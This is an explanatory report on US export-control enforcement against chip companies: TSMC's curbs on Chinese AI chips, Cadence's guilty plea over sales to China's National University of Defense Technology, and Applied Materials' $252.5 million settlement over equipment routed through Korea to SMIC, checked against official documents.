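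TSMC reacted within a day. It ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story from Taipei. Until then, TSMC had been able to check the computing power of certain Chinese designs to see whether they fell outside the controls. This is hard to reconcile with its argument that foundries may be unable to verify performance. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre technology before 19 November, two years after the order that Freifeld and Potkin had reported. Reuters could not verify how those chips were made.

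## Cadence's guilty plea and the Applied Materials settlement

Sales staff in China for Cadence Design Systems, based in San Jose, California, knew who their customer was, and some hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance department. TSMC, by contrast, maintains that a foundry cannot fully see who ends up using its chips.

Cadence makes electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips and check them before manufacture. A large processor contains billions of transistors, and faults are expensive to fix after manufacture, so engineers first simulate the circuit to check that it works. Cadence sells simulation software and machines that speed up the simulation. It also licenses ready-made circuit designs that customers can build into their own chips.

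The customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which operates under China's Central Military Commission. BIS put it on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 because it had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. BIS believed these machines supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Losing access to American processors gave the university a reason to design its own, which required EDA tools. BIS controls the tools in this case only lightly, but Cadence needed a licence because NUDT was on the Entity List.

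### Freifeld's report and the official documents

Freifeld published *Top US Chip Design Software Maker Fined $140 Mil* with Reuters on 28 July 2025, before the official announcement later that day. Two people familiar with the matter told her that Cadence had agreed to pay $140 million but that the deal was not final. One said Cadence had sold to the university about 50 times under the name Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. Another linked the sales to Phytium, a chip developer with roots in the university.

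Cadence had already told investors about a Commerce Department subpoena in February 2021, a Justice Department subpoena in November 2023, and settlement talks that began in December 2024. But its filing described the matter only as "historical sales by Cadence to customers in China". Freifeld's sources supplied the amount and the number of sales.

The main documents for checking Freifeld's reporting are the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*.

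| | Freifeld's report | Official documents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $140 million | $140.6 million after credits |
| Status of the deal | not final | plea agreement signed on 27 July, subject to a judge's approval |
| Dealings through CSCC | about 50 sales, 2015 to 2020 | 56 transactions (34 sales, 22 loans), September 2015 to September 2020 |
| Value of the goods | no figure | $45.3 million, including $9.9 million of loaned equipment |
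| Phytium | linked to sales for the university | took over CSCC's contracts in late 2020 |
| Staff | several dismissals | two dismissals and one departure |
| Criminal outcome | no mention | guilty plea to one count of conspiracy |

The report is largely accurate on the facts it covers. Its main omission is the guilty plea, which matters more to a company's record than the money. Freifeld also called the whole sum a fine, although about a third of it was forfeiture of the proceeds of the crime. Her sources said the deal was not final, but they may have been a day behind, or they may have been referring to the judge's approval.

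The government's counts of Cadence's exports are inconsistent. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the case, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, states that Cadence exported tools "at least 59 times" through September 2020. Cadence's plea agreement gives "at least 56", and BIS also counted 56 transactions with CSCC. BIS charged 61 violations in all. Of the other five, two concerned Phytium and three concerned software downloads by Huawei, the Russian chipmaker Mikron and the Chinese foundry SMIC after they were added to the Entity List. Adding those three downloads to the 56 gives 59, but those downloads did not involve the university. The department has not explained its number, and 56 is the safer one to use.

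The website that republished Freifeld's story ran a line under the headline claiming that the university had used Cadence's software "to simulate nuclear explosions". Neither Freifeld nor the government alleged that Cadence's design tools had been used this way. The government's belief concerned the university's supercomputers.

### What the sales staff knew

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, the document that formally charges Cadence, dates the conspiracy from February 2015, the month BIS listed NUDT, to April 2021. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff that sales to the university would now require licences. Cadence had only one such officer until 2019.

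CSCC had been a customer since 2002. Cadence's database listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist, while 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary installed hardware on that campus and knew they were working in a military facility. A salesperson sent software licence keys to staff at their university email addresses.

In May 2015 the head of sales in China emailed colleagues about what to call this customer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the email told them to write CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". BIS quoted more of the original, which is less explicit: "Be careful we call CSCC", followed by the Chinese name and "is OK". The instruction was probably meant to keep the listed university's name from compliance staff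 who read only English, though neither agency said so.

Later messages are harder to read as innocent. In January 2016 the salesperson responsible for the account wrote to a professor at the university that they could keep using the CSCC name or any other. In October 2019 a sales director told a colleague to recall a weekly email about Chinese customers. The replacement omitted a reference to the People's Liberation Army in connection with CSCC.

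Commissions explain some of this behaviour. Commissions potentially attributable to CSCC made up almost half of the salesperson's total pay in 2020. The share was below 1.5 per cent for three more senior people, including a vice president for the Asia-Pacific region, so they had much less to gain personally.

### The transfer to Phytium

In mid-2020, new BIS rules on military customers prompted Cadence's compliance staff to review its Chinese accounts. They found no public record that CSCC existed and saw that its contacts used university email addresses. Cadence ended its relationship with CSCC around 10 September 2020.

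Cadence then agreed to let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, which was not yet on the Entity List. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity, obtained addresses away from the university and had Phytium sign a promise not to let listed organisations use the tools.

Despite those checks, moving the tools CSCC held to any new owner without BIS's permission violated the EAR. The regulations forbid a company to transfer an item it knows was exported illegally, and Cadence had reason to know this about CSCC's tools.

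Senior executives also had a warning about the new owner. In October 2020 the head of CSCC complained to one of them about the suspension and wrote that CSCC "is effectively Feiteng", Phytium's Chinese name. The executive forwarded the message to others. From November 2020 to February 2021 Cadence transferred software and circuit designs to Phytium, which paid nothing for the contracts. Cadence stopped in March 2021 before transferring any hardware, and BIS listed Phytium on 8 April.

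*DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, by Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, objects to the criminal case against the American parent. It argues that neither agency alleged a willful violation by an employee of the parent, and that a parent is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does. Prosecutors would have to show that the parent controlled the subsidiary's conduct, and the lawyers thought the published documents showed little attempt to do so.

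Their objection is stronger for the sales to CSCC, which staff in China concealed, than for the transfer to Phytium, which Cadence itself approved after learning about CSCC. They also did not discuss a link described in the plea agreement. The Asia-Pacific vice president, who met the head of CSCC many times, reported to Cadence's chief revenue officer for part of the period. No court decided whether their objection was right, because Cadence agreed to accept responsibility for its subsidiary's employees.

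### How the penalties come to $140.6 million

The Justice Department and BIS set penalties for Cadence totaling $213.1 million, then counted part of each payment towards the other. DLA Piper (2025) reports that half of the BIS penalty was due within 30 days and that BIS suspended the other half on condition that Cadence paid the criminal fine.

| $ million | Amount set | Credited or suspended | Amount paid |
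|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | 72.489 | 24.833 | 47.656 |
| Criminal forfeiture | 45.305 | 0 | 45.305 |
| BIS penalty | 95.312 | 47.656 | 47.656 |
| Total | 213.106 | 72.489 | 140.617 |

After the credits, Cadence paid exactly $47,656,000 each for the criminal fine and the BIS penalty. The reductions in the middle column add up to exactly the original criminal fine, so Cadence paid the same total as it would have with the full BIS penalty, the forfeiture and no criminal fine.

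The Justice Department started from the maximum fine, twice the $45.3 million gain, and took off 20 per cent, or about $18 million, for cooperation. Since the civil penalty offset the whole criminal fine anyway, the reduction may have saved Cadence no money, unless the agencies would have arranged the credits differently without it.

Cadence received only partial credit because it had not, on its own initiative, obtained certain employee communications or arranged interviews with certain staff in China. It did identify important documents that were unfavourable to it and brought one foreign-based employee to the United States for an interview. It got no credit for voluntary disclosure. Its compliance staff had discovered the link to the university by September 2020, about five months before the first subpoena. Duffy and colleagues thought the department was unlikely to have required a guilty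 plea if Cadence had reported itself during that time.

### What the court has done

A federal judge in San Jose has to approve the plea agreement, and either side may withdraw if the judge rejects the agreed sentence. Cadence and the prosecutors asked for the plea and sentencing to be on the same day. Cadence would then start three years of probation, during which it would report annually to the department on its compliance programme.

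There is little sign of what happened next. *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), a U.S. Department of Justice case page last updated on 12 September 2025, still states that Cadence "had agreed to plead guilty". Cadence's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of the annual report it filed in February 2026, states that the company paid the $140.6 million during 2025 but does not mention a sentencing. The payment does not show that the judge had acted, because the agreement required Cadence to pay the criminal penalty within ten business days of signing. It is therefore safer to write that Cadence agreed to plead guilty than that a court convicted it.

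### Applied Materials and the Korean detour

Applied Materials, another California company, makes machines for chip factories. In November 2023 Freifeld reported that it was under criminal investigation over equipment for SMIC, China's leading foundry. Freifeld and Ward (2026) reported in *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* that the company had made the equipment in Massachusetts, shipped it to a subsidiary in South Korea and sent it on to SMIC after BIS listed SMIC in December 2020.

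The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, which closed the civil case in February 2026, confirms that route. The equipment was for ion implanters, machines that drive charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. BIS valued it at about $126 million. Freifeld and Ward reported that value without comparing it with any estimate from 2023. They also repeated the department's statement of 56 illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022, but in the order BIS charged 54 shipments and two attempts, one of them in November 2020, when SMIC was not yet on the Entity List but a BIS letter already required a licence.

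Applied Materials started planning in spring 2020 to route equipment through Korea, in case customers such as SMIC became subject to military restrictions. It would partly build the equipment in Massachusetts, send it to Korea with the remaining parts, finish and test it there, and ship it to China. On 25 September, BIS told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to ship the equipment to SMIC. The next day, a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea.

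Applied Materials' trade compliance group believed that enough work in Korea would "substantially transform" the equipment into a foreign product outside the EAR. That test exists in customs law but not in the EAR. BIS concluded that the equipment was American throughout, because production began in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there.

Applied Materials (2026) attributed the violations to its "misunderstanding" of the rules and announced that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action. The company agreed to pay BIS $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum. It must also complete two internal audits, and BIS can impose a three-year export ban if the company fails to pay or to deliver the audits.

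### Why prosecutors charged only one of them

The Justice Department has not publicly explained why it dropped the Applied Materials case, but the likely reason is the evidence on willfulness, which the government must prove only in a criminal case. Cadence's sales staff knew that the university was on the list and that CSCC was the university, and they hid this from compliance staff. At Applied Materials, the compliance staff themselves approved the shipments based on a legal theory, and the company was openly applying for licences to send the same kind of equipment directly to SMIC.

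BIS's charges reflect the difference. It charged Cadence's dealings with CSCC under a provision on acting with knowledge of a violation, and the 54 completed Applied Materials shipments under a provision that does not require knowledge.

There is some evidence against Applied Materials, which set up the Korean process for a single restricted customer, feared losing more than $1 billion a year if that customer went elsewhere, and manually overrode the automatic blocks on its shipments. The law firm Arnold & Porter called this "evidence of active evasion" in *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). That is harsher than BIS's own finding that the company had mistaken beliefs about the law. The company's reading of the law was convenient, but a prosecutor would have had to prove that the people who applied it did not believe it.

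### Have fines really gone up?

In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase in enforcement and fines for people who break the rules". The two settlements bear this out when the penalties are measured against the legal maximum. Applied Materials paid the maximum, and Duffy and colleagues thought Cadence's BIS penalty appeared to be the maximum too. Seagate had paid about 14 per cent of the maximum in 2023. Applied Materials got no discount for misreading the rules, although BIS could have threatened further charges if the company had refused to settle.

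Bosch was an exception, paying about a quarter of the maximum in June 2026 after reporting itself and becoming the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. The increase therefore seems to affect mainly companies that don't report themselves.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, also found that penalties were rising in its September 2026 analysis, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. It noted that pending legislation could raise them further and that government training and outreach had slowed. The slowdown is awkward when penalties are rising, because training is most useful to companies that misread the rules, as BIS found Applied Materials had done.

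In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in Commerce's monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration, without giving the underlying figures. The claim seems implausible for total penalties. Commerce imposed Seagate's $300 million penalty under Biden, so eighteen times the Biden total would be at least $5.4 billion. The BIS penalties for Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch come to about $384 million before credits. The departments may have compared typical penalties or chosen particular periods, but they did not say so.

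The Applied Materials fine is the second-highest imposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only if the ranking is limited to "standalone" penalties, the category BIS used for Seagate's $300 million fine in 2023. ZTE's $1 billion penalty in 2018 was larger than both, but that category excludes it because ZTE also faced a criminal case. Including ZTE puts Applied Materials third at best. In BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), officials called the fine "the second-highest penalty ever imposed by BIS" without that limit, and Supply Chain Dive named Seagate's as the highest.
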